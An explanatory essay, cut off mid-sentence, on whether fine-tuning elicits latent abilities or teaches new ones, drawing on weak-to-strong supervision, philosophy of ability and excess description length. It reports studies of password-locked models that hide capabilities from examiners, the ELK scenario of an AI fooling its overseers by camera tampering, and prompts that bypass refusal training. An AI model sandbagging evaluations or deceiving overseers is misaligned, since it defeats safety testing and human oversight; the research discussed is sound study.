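# Is the distinction between eliciting knowledge and teaching new skills well defined?

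## What the question is and why it is asked

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards to make it better at particular tasks. When the further training works, it may have brought out an ability that the model already had but did not show in ordinary use. Researchers call this elicitation, and they call the hidden ability latent. Alternatively, the training may have taught the model an ability that it lacked. People who work on these systems use both descriptions freely, but it is unclear whether there is always a fact about which one is correct.

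The answer matters for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and more predictable. Suppose a company tests a new model for skill at breaking into industrial control systems, sees it fail, and publishes the parameters. A stranger with a handful of examples may have the skill working the same day if it was latent, but will first need a large supply of expert material if it was absent. The company cannot tell from the failed test which is the case, since both can produce the same score. Donoway and colleagues respond with a measure, in bits, of what training adds to a model.

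### Training a model and reading it out

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in real text. The loss on that token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so the loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such shift is called a gradient update. The model that results from an enormous number of these updates, before any further training, is called a base model.

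Fine-tuning continues training the base model with gradient updates. In fine-tuning by examples, developers supply tasks together with good answers, and the updates make those answers more probable. In fine-tuning by reward, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and the updates make the highly graded ones more probable. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of fifty rounds, the model answered 640 problems and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. Fine-tuning by reward can strengthen only what the model sometimes produces unaided, a limitation that fine-tuning by examples does not share. The method failed when Greenblatt and colleagues started from a model that they had made to emit random tokens, because it produced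 no good answers to reward.

To find out what a model can do, somebody has to do something to it. Any procedure for this purpose is a readout. The simplest is a prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue, which may contain instructions or a few worked examples. Because a model returns probabilities, a program can also sample from them repeatedly and get different answers to the same prompt. Researchers then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

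pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@100 of about 63 percent. An observer who checks one answer will conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, but will probably conclude that it can after checking a hundred.

A probe bypasses the model's answers. It is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, usually still gave the correct answer, especially on the middle layers.

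A short fine-tuning run can also serve as a readout: the experimenter trains the model on a few examples and sees whether the ability appears. This causes much of the difficulty in separating eliciting from teaching, because fine-tuning can both reveal and change what a model can do, and the gradient updates are the same in both uses. Every readout also has a budget, which is a limit on the samples, examples, trainable parameters or computation that the experimenter allows.

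### Where the vocabulary comes from

The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" goes back to an Alignment Research Center report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system is built around a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

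Yet they argued that the predictor must in some sense "know" (their quotation marks) about the tampering, since it could not otherwise have correctly predicted what the camera would show once the camera had stopped showing the room. So they proposed training an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans can supply the training answers only for simple situations that they fully understand, and at least two quite different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. Another, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ exactly where a person would be fooled. Christiano and colleagues therefore worried about getting honest access to knowledge that they assumed the predictor had.

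The same premise, in a form that people could experiment on, stands behind the work of a team at OpenAI two years later. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how humans might supervise models more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the human. First they fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label fresh examples, with whatever mistakes it made. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to get a ceiling for comparison. Their score for the student is the performance gap recovered:

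PGR = (student's performance − weak supervisor's performance) / (ceiling performance − weak supervisor's performance).

A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. If the supervisor gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student 70 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

Across 22 language-classification tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors. When the difference in size was largest, with GPT-4 as the student and a roughly GPT-2-level model as the supervisor, the median PGR was about 25 percent. It rose to nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On a harder task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only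 about a tenth of the performance gap.

To explain why a student might outdo the labels it learns from, Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then doesn't need to teach a new capability, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Their hopes for supervising very capable models depend on this. They acknowledged that their own tasks might make the idea look better than it is. Pretraining text probably contained many questions like the ones in the tests, and for the largest models a prompt with five worked examples often did about as well as fine-tuning. Also, the ceiling represents the strong model's full knowledge only if fine-tuning on correct labels teaches it nothing.

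One of their side experiments is harder to classify as eliciting or teaching. On a subset of the tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, against 82 percent for fine-tuning on correct labels. When the student model had first been trained on the weak labels, the probes reached 78 percent. Burns and colleagues took this to mean that weak supervision had made the right concept more salient inside the model. The results are equally consistent with the training having built part of the concept.

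Later work has kept the elicitation explanation and added to it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), researchers repeated the set-up with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the same tasks, and sorted the test questions by which models got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time, which imitation of the supervisor cannot explain. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was still right 42.2 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passing from the weak model to the strong one. The 42.2 percent figure probably overstates the transfer. Burns and colleagues had turned these tasks into two-way choices, so a second training run of the same large model would also get some of these questions right, simply by differing from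 the first. But gains were larger on tasks where supervisor and student made less similar mistakes, as one would expect if the student were learning from the supervisor, and this pattern survived, though much weaker, when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

Theorists have since tried to say when the effect should occur. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already placed it in a favourable region, and that its improvement then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the process as eliciting latent features, but its mathematical model assumes that the student has knowledge of the task from the start, so the result is not evidence that real students have it.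 *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a student that brings a hard, general skill from pretraining and gains an easier, more specialised one from the supervisor, so the student is both elicited and taught. It can lose the hard skill again if it trains too long on the supervisor's labels.

### A hidden ability and an invented directory

Some cases are much cleaner, such as the models that Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately built with a latent ability. They wanted to test whether fine-tuning would reveal a dangerous capability that a model hides from its examiners, but few natural examples were available. They fine-tuned a capable model to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming problems, the capable model was Deepseek-7B-Coder, with seven billion parameters, and the weaker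 one was Pythia-1B, with one billion. The resulting password-locked model programs poorly without the password. Worked examples in the prompt and simple tricks for getting round a model's restrictions did not restore its performance, and guessing the password helped only when the guess was very close.

Then they tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. It is hard to describe this as teaching, because the models already had the ability, as the password would have shown, and one solved programming problem is too little to teach a model to program.

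Even so, the number of examples needed is an imperfect sign of what was hidden. Unlocking performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples, although the experimenters had locked that ability in the same way. They suggest that a single answer letter provides less information for training than a full written solution. They also warn that their models had trained directly on the strong answers, which may have made the hidden ability easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning.

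Fine-tuning a model on an invented telephone directory is a clear case of teaching. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that joins common first names to common surnames and gives each invented person an invented number. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers drawn from this list, then asked for the numbers and counted only exact matches as correct. Prompting could not have elicited the numbers before fine-tuning. If the ten digits are random, a guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right.

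The training here used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original parameters and adds a small trainable correction. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose sizes depend on a number r, the rank. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million entries, rank 1 adds 8,192 trainable parameters and rank 64 adds 524,288. The experimenter can therefore control the capacity available for new material by changing the rank. Back and colleagues found that, at a given rank, recall collapses once the directory grows past a certain size, and that this size is larger at higher ranks.

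Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, ran a directory test of the same kind. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B recalled 2.3 percent of the numbers at rank 1, 55.5 percent at rank 8 and all of them at rank 64. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, recalled 0.5 percent at rank 1 and 59.3 percent at rank 64. It also reached 100 percent at rank 64 when Xu and colleagues concentrated the training on tokens to which the model still assigned a probability below 50 percent. Llama's shortfall at that rank therefore came from the training method rather than from the capacity of the added parameters.

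Training a locked model on one solved problem unlocks others that it did not see in training, whereas learning a hundred entries of the directory does not help a model with the next one. Pretraining still supplies the English needed to understand the question, the habit of answering, and the format of a telephone number, so only the pairing of names with digits has to come from the training data.

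### What it would mean for the distinction to be ill defined

A distinction can have a clear case on each side and still be poorly defined for the cases in between. Distinctions can be flawed in at least three ways, and critics of the one between elicitation and teaching tend to confuse them.

The distinction may lack a sharp boundary, as the word "tall" does. No exact height separates tall people from the rest, and competent speakers will hesitate or disagree about some people. The word is still useful because everyone can sort the obvious cases, and anyone who needs more precision can measure. If elicitation and teaching are like this, nobody should expect to find an exact number of examples at which one becomes the other. Christiano seems to have been comfortable with a limit of this sort. In the abstract of a talk that Adrian Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano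 argued that eliciting a model's knowledge would do much for safety even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. Vagueness by itself is therefore a poor reason to give up the distinction, unless the cases people care about are all borderline.

A distinction may also depend on something its users have left unstated. In physics, the question of whether two distant events happen at the same time is incomplete rather than vague. It has an exact answer, but only once somebody specifies a frame of reference. Greenblatt and colleagues come close to this point when they define what it is for a model to possess a capability. The model must show the capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not in effect provide the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator,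 but could not include a French–English dictionary. By their own account, the definition leaves out abilities that no prompt reveals but that a little fine-tuning would easily bring out. Donoway and colleagues, by contrast, call an ability latent when a small amount of fine-tuning may suffice to elicit it. If a model fails under every prompt but succeeds after training on three examples, it lacked the ability by the first standard and probably had it by the second. The two groups need not disagree about anything in the model. They allow different methods of revealing an ability, and the question "does the model already have this ability?" leaves the method unspecified.

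Finally, one question may combine several that usually have the same answer. For most of history, asking whether someone had died meant asking about breath, heartbeat and brain together, because they stopped together. Once ventilators could keep a patient breathing after the brain had stopped, doctors had to decide which one they meant. "Elicited or taught?" may also combine several questions: whether information about the task was already in the parameters, how small an intervention was enough to reveal the ability, and whether the training data supplied what the model now uses. For a password-locked programmer, the answers all point to elicitation, and for the numbers in the invented directory, they all point to teaching. The answers differ for the student that combines a general skill from pretraining with a specialized one from its supervisor.

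These faults can occur together, but they need different fixes. If the boundary is merely blurred, researchers can use a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. If a term is missing, experimenters have to state the readout and its budget before they report a result. If the word covers several questions, a scale and a stated budget won't be enough until researchers say which question they are using the measurement to answer.

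## What philosophers have said about having an ability and being able to acquire it

The distinction between what someone can do and what they could learn to do is at least as old as Aristotle. In *On the Soul*, written in the fourth century BC, he described three senses of the word "knower". A child who has never had a lesson is a knower in a weak sense, because human beings can come to know things. A person who has learned grammar but is busy with something else is a knower in a stronger sense. In the fullest sense, a knower is someone who is using the knowledge now, for instance by recognising a particular letter A.

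Aristotle calls both a child and a grammarian who isn't using his knowledge potential knowers. To become an actual knower, the child needs instruction, which changes him, while the grammarian needs only to want to use his knowledge, provided that nothing outside him prevents it. Aristotle doubts that starting to use knowledge changes a person at all, and compares it to building a house, which it would be absurd to say alters the builder. He concludes that whatever leads from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". He had no separate names for the two kinds of potential, so he illustrated them with the example that we mean different things when we say that a boy might be a general and when we say it of a grown man.

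Aristotle uses two tests to distinguish learning a skill from using it. The first is whether a lesson or a mere wish starts the process, and the second is whether the person is different afterwards. The tests usually agree, but they can give different results because using a skill often improves it. Someone who recites a half-remembered poem, for example, will probably know it better when she has finished. It still makes sense to ask which lines she could have recited before she began, but we can't tell from the recital alone.

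### The slave boy and the doubled square

Aristotle's teacher, Plato, had presented a more extreme view in the *Meno*, where Socrates claims that there is no such thing as teaching and that what looks like learning is the soul recollecting what it already knows. When Meno asks for proof, Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek and has never studied geometry, and promises to do nothing but ask him questions.

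Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long. The boy works out that its area is four square feet and agrees that another square could have twice the area, eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of that square would be, and the boy answers that they would be double, or four feet. But a square with sides of four feet has an area of sixteen, four times the original. The side must therefore be longer than two feet and shorter than four, so the boy tries three, which gives an area of nine. He then admits that he does not know. Socrates remarks that the boy is better off than when he wrongly thought he knew.

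The boy could not have found the correct length by guessing fractions, because it is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, which no fraction equals exactly. Socrates therefore turns from numbers to lines. He puts four of the original squares together to make a large square of sixteen square feet. Then he draws a diagonal across each small square, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square into halves of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

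Socrates argues from this that the answers came out of the boy's own head, and that because nobody has taught him geometry in this life, his soul must have possessed the knowledge before he was born. Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, saw this as a rare chance to compare a Greek theory with the data behind it, and proposed to look at the data first. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare break the argument into steps, one of which is that nobody told the boy what to say during the questioning.

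That step is weakest at the diagonal, which the boy never proposes. Socrates draws it and asks how big the inner square is, and the boy says he does not understand. Socrates then asks whether each line has cut off half of a small square, and the boy says yes. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the boy speaks eighteen times in this last part of the lesson. Eleven replies are plain agreement, five are small numbers, one is the admission that he does not understand, and one picks out a line Socrates has already drawn.

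Still, the boy contributed something. He did the arithmetic, and he gave up his first two answers because he could see that sixteen and nine are not eight. This is good evidence that he could follow a proof, but poor evidence that he already had the theorem. Socrates partly concedes this. He says the boy's true notions have only "been stirred up in him, as in a dream", and that the boy would come to know the matter properly if somebody often asked him the same questions in different forms. That also describes a course in geometry, which is a problem for the theory that the boy is recollecting the theorem rather than being taught it.

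Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, ran something like a test of the objection. They asked modern participants Socrates' questions, and according to TIME, the students among them even made the slave boy's mistakes. They then asked the participants to double a square of a different size. Almost half could not, although they had followed every question, including the argument about the diagonal. If the questions had uncovered a general truth in these people, the size of the square should not have mattered. They seem to have picked up an answer about one figure.

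The people who succeeded are harder to interpret. Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, in *Socratic dialog is very effective, but only for a few*, describe the same split between participants who can solve only the problem in the dialogue and those who can then solve it for any square. But someone who learned the rule during the questioning would solve it for other squares just as well as someone who already knew the rule. A test before the questioning would help to tell them apart, and the slave boy failed his. A believer in recollection will reply that he had the knowledge but could not yet reach it. The dialogue doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to prefer it to the simpler view that he learned.

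### Beliefs that people hold and beliefs that they are ready to form

When Socrates says that the boy had true notions "in him", he could mean that the boy had dispositional beliefs or that he had only dispositions to believe, a distinction Robert Audi drew in 1994. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds without having it in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but he still believes it while eating breakfast or sleeping. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the occasion comes. A woman sitting with her back to a window does not yet believe that it has started to rain, but she would form that belief as soon as she turned round.

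Harry retrieves something and the woman acquires something, but an observer who questions them may get a correct answer from both within a second or two. A wrong or hesitant answer also doesn't show that a belief is missing. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss Kate, a student who has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died. Just as she reaches the exam question about it, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603" and feels that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she believed it throughout and that panic only blocked her access to the belief. She had stored the date while studying, her correct "guess" was presumably no accident, and she will probably recall the date easily once she calms down.

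Kate's case is fairly easy because her studies put that very date into her memory. A belief is harder to classify when someone knows everything needed to form it but has never done so. Most people who know that there are eight planets have never considered whether there are fewer than 4,017, though they would agree at once. Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief as information available to mind, and they include simple truths of arithmetic that a person has never considered. On Audi's division, these are more naturally described as things the person is disposed to believe.

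One proposal, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that, on this view, there may be a sharp line between beliefs the mind has stored and those it has not, but there is no sharp line between an implicit belief and something that merely follows from one's beliefs, because swiftness comes in degrees. The slave boy's theorem follows from things about halves and sums that he accepted without hesitation, but he could not derive it swiftly. The proposal needs some limit on the derivation, because otherwise anybody who accepts the axioms of geometry would already believe every theorem.

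### Succeeding if one tried

Abilities raise a similar difficulty, because a person who fails to perform may lack the ability or only the opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes specific abilities from general ones. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, which her training gave her. Someone who has never played cannot serve either, but she needs lessons, not just a racquet and a court.

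Many philosophers have tried to define ability by what would happen if the person tried. In its simplest form, the conditional analysis runs as follows:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

David Hume suggested something close to this definition in the eighteenth century. He described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines, and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. Aristotle's grammarian also fits the definition, since he can use his knowledge whenever he wishes. The definition gives the right answer in many ordinary cases, but there are well-known counterexamples in which someone meets it without having the ability, or has the ability without meeting it.

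In an example by Keith Lehrer, somebody offers a man a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, so the conditional is true of him. But he cannot bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one. The opposite problem arises with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false of her on this occasion, but the miss does not show that she is unable to make easy putts.

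The golfer's case is the easier of the two to explain. Romy Jaster proposed in 2020 that a person has an ability if she succeeds often enough across the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. On this view, a golfer who would sink 95 out of 100 such putts has the ability even when she misses. But somebody has to specify which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

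Mandelkern and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent can do A if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tried to do it, she would do A. Reaching for the red candy is presumably not practically available to the man in the candy example. But calling an action practically available to someone seems very close to saying that he is able to do it, and they do not define the phrase in other terms. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as a glass's fragility is a disposition to break when struck. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

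Another weakness matters more for the distinction between having an ability and being able to acquire it. A woman who knows no Finnish and sets out to speak it will succeed in a few years if she persists. In one sense she would speak Finnish if she tried, but her trying would consist largely of learning. The conditional identifies a present ability only if the attempt leaves her largely unchanged.

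Philosophers met a version of this problem when they tried to define an object's fragility by what would happen if something struck it. Packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking, as panic kept Kate from remembering. A fragile glass might also turn to steel just before the blow, and so never break. Conversely, a steel cup might turn to glass just before the hammer lands. It would break if someone struck it, but it is not fragile now, because the test causes the weakness it appears to reveal. Researchers who read information out of neural networks face this worry in practice, since their method of reading might supply the answer.

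### What stands in for trying in a machine learning model

Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the conditional analysis to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, with language models as their main example. They identify a model by its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt, the sampling method and the other machinery around it as background conditions. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across instances of the task: if the output is "best explained by its being directed at" the task, then the model succeeds.

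The phrase in quotation marks takes the place of trying, and it does not require the model to have a will. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model might return 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model again returns the correct sum, but it would still return 57 after the change to 24, so this output is no evidence that it can add.

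To evaluate a model in this way, an experimenter gives it many instances of the task under several sets of background conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. This gives a reason for excluding prompts that contain the answer, which Greenblatt and colleagues excluded by requiring a "reasonable" prompt. Requiring reliability also rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. This model has some chance of producing any correct answer, but it has hardly any abilities.

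They acknowledge that the behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and that it is hard to apply to a task such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. In such cases an experimenter may have to examine the computation inside the model.

Because the account requires success only under some favourable conditions, a model can have an ability and still perform badly under others. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* reports that two education researchers gave ChatGPT the problem from *Meno* and found that it preferred its own approach and made mistakes, despite "knowing" the classical solution. The chatbot was in roughly the opposite position to the slave boy, who ended up agreeing to a solution he had probably not known before.

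Fine-tuning is a harder case because it changes the parameters, which identify the model. Harding and Sharadin therefore hold that there are two models after fine-tuning, and that an ability that appears only then belongs, strictly speaking, to the new one. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. But they add that if fine-tuning produces the ability with very little computation, compared for example with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

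Harding and Sharadin also describe the effects of fine-tuning in terms of what a model tries to do. Developers often fine-tune a model on human preferences so that it will refuse harmful requests. This changes the model little compared with its earlier training, and users can often get around it with a clever prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it mostly changes how often the model attempts the harmful task and has little effect on how well it does when it tries. The same distinction could apply to training that improves a model. If the model hardly ever attempted a task before and now attempts it successfully, the training may have brought out an ability it already had. If it was already attempting the task and failing, it more plausibly had something to learn.

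An extreme case raises the problem of Lehrer's candy for this account. If preference training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, it would seem right to say that the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional is definitely true or false for a model. They suggest borrowing the idea of a practically available action and measuring availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that would count as performing the action. This makes availability clearer, but also a matter of degree.

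### How much help a test may give

Despite their differences, these philosophers give a principled reason to separate having an ability from being able to acquire it. A person or a model already has an ability if it would succeed as it now is, given the wish and the opportunity. If it would succeed only after changing in the respect that matters to the task, it has a capacity to learn. The grammarian and the tennis player without a racquet clearly have their abilities, while the untaught child and the beginner clearly have only the capacity to learn them.

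Neither Plato nor Aristotle says how much help a learner can receive before the help, rather than the learner, accounts for the success. Socrates could have begun by telling the boy to stop thinking about the sides of the square. He could then have told him to look at the corners, drawn one diagonal, then all four, and finally announced the answer. The boy deserves a good deal of credit if the first hint is enough, but he has clearly not found the theorem for himself if he succeeds only at the end of this series.

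Changes inside the person are no easier to limit. Aristotle allowed for external obstacles, but Kate's panic and the aversion to red candy are internal. A minute of calm would restore Kate's memory, and it would be odd to call that teaching. The man with the aversion might need a year of therapy, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it released an ability he already had or gave him a new one. Memory experiments provide a case in between. People who have memorised pairs of words may recall almost none of them two weeks later, yet relearn them more easily than they first learned them. They cannot produce the words at will, so by Aristotle's standard they no longer know them, but they have retained something from the first time.

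Harding and Sharadin's account has the same gap. If the model described earlier, which fails under every prompt but succeeds after fine-tuning on three examples, was attempting the task all along, then by their definition it lacked the ability before fine-tuning, because its attempts did not reliably succeed under any background conditions. That it needed so little fine-tuning is then not evidence that it had the ability, unless this suggests that an undiscovered prompt would work. Small changes to the parameters could instead count as background conditions, but then someone would have to specify how small. Harding and Sharadin do not set a threshold. They suggest that the amount of computation needed for the fine-tuning might measure how hard the ability is to elicit, but leave the idea to future work.

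## The view that eliciting and teaching are two kinds of change

Harding and Sharadin proposed measuring the computation that fine-tuning needs, but Donoway and colleagues measure how much information the model learns from its training examples. They argue that a model with a latent ability has much less to learn from these examples than a model without it. An experimenter could see the difference in the ordinary records of a training run, without looking inside the model. If they are right, eliciting and teaching are two kinds of change, and researchers can tell them apart even when the model has the same starting score in both cases and the same final score.

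### Sending labels with a model that is still learning

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from data compression theory. If two people agree in advance on how probable each possible message is, they can design a code in which a message of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so likely messages are short. A message with a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits, and a message that is certain takes none. A language model's loss on a correct answer has the same formula when the logarithm is base 2, so the loss is the number of bits needed to send that answer to someone who has the same model.

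Now suppose that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have a copy. Both have the base model, the list of training questions and the same training program, with the same settings and random seeds. Only Alice has the correct answers, or labels. She could send Bob billions of parameters, but it is cheaper to send the labels and let him repeat the training:

1. Alice and Bob each run the model on the first question and get the same probabilities for the possible answers.
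2. Alice encodes the correct label using those probabilities and sends it, at a cost of −log₂ p bits.
3. Bob decodes the label, which he can do because he has the same probabilities.
4. Both train on that question and label, so their models change in the same way.
5. They repeat the procedure on the next question with the updated model.

Once Alice has sent every label, Bob's model is identical to hers. If she trained on the same examples several more times, he can do the same without her sending any more bits. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the model's losses on each example, recorded just before it trained on that example. This sum is called the prequential description length, from "predictive" and "sequential".

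Some of those bits do not represent anything the model could learn. If a tenth of the labels are typing errors, for instance, new errors will surprise even the best model. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i at first exposure and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples that it did not train on. The remainder is the information that the model took from the labels and can use on new examples. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of the same type could achieve, which experimenters rarely know. EDL uses the loss that the model actually achieved.

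As a simple check, suppose a program assigns one of four letters to each question at random. Each label takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, and each new label still takes 2 bits to encode with the finished model. EDL for n labels is therefore 2n − 2n = 0, even if the model has memorised the whole training set. Overconfidence from memorising could make EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value cannot be negative if training updates do not, on average, make the model worse on new examples.

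EDL measures only learning that helps on the chosen test, so it can be zero even in a clear case of teaching, such as training a model to memorize the invented telephone directory. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to encode. If the test uses the same entries as the training, EDL can reach about 33 bits per entry. If the test uses only people who were not in the training set, EDL is zero, because their numbers are just as unpredictable after training as before.

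*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a very similar quantity for a different purpose. It proposes the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as a rough measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Donoway and colleagues add the claim that such a quantity can distinguish eliciting from teaching.

### Two runs with the same start and finish

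In an invented example, two models train on questions with four possible answers. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits, equivalent to guessing evenly among the options, and finish at 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87 percent on the correct answer. In the fast run, the losses on eight successive examples are 2.0, 0.4 and then 0.2 six times, a total of 3.6 bits. In the slow run, they are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.6, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 9.6 bits. Either finished model would need 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 bits for eight new labels. Subtracting this from each total gives an EDL of 2.0 bits for the fast run and 8.0 bits for the slow one.

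Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. To illustrate this, the next loss in each run can stand in for the test loss after n examples, with 0.2 used after the eighth. The first three losses in the slow run add up to 5.9 bits and the next loss is 1.6, so EDL after three examples is 5.9 − 3 × 1.6 = 1.1 bits, or 0.37 bits per example.

| Examples (n) | Fast run: loss | Fast run: EDL | Fast run: EDL per example | Slow run: loss | Slow run: EDL | Slow run: EDL per example |
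|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.00 |

In the fast run, the model gets most of the information from the first example, so EDL per example only falls as more examples are added. In the slow run, the first example does not help with the second at all. EDL per example then rises to 1.22 bits after six examples and falls once there is little left to learn. Donoway and colleagues treat a curve that only falls as a sign of elicitation and one that rises before it falls as a sign of teaching.

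They also expect elicitation to have a small total EDL relative to the improvement, and teaching to have a large one. Both models in the example improve by 1.8 bits per answer. Dividing the total EDL by this improvement gives about 1.1 for the fast run and 4.4 for the slow run. Each ratio is the number of examples the run would have taken if the loss had stayed at its starting value and then dropped all at once. The EDL has to be compared with the improvement because a model that already performs well before training has little room to improve, and so also has a small EDL.

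To explain why teaching should produce a rise, Donoway and colleagues borrow the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. Suppose a task involves K separate concepts, each training example illustrates one of them at random, and a single example is enough to learn a concept. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every later question about it. Then the expected EDL per example is approximately

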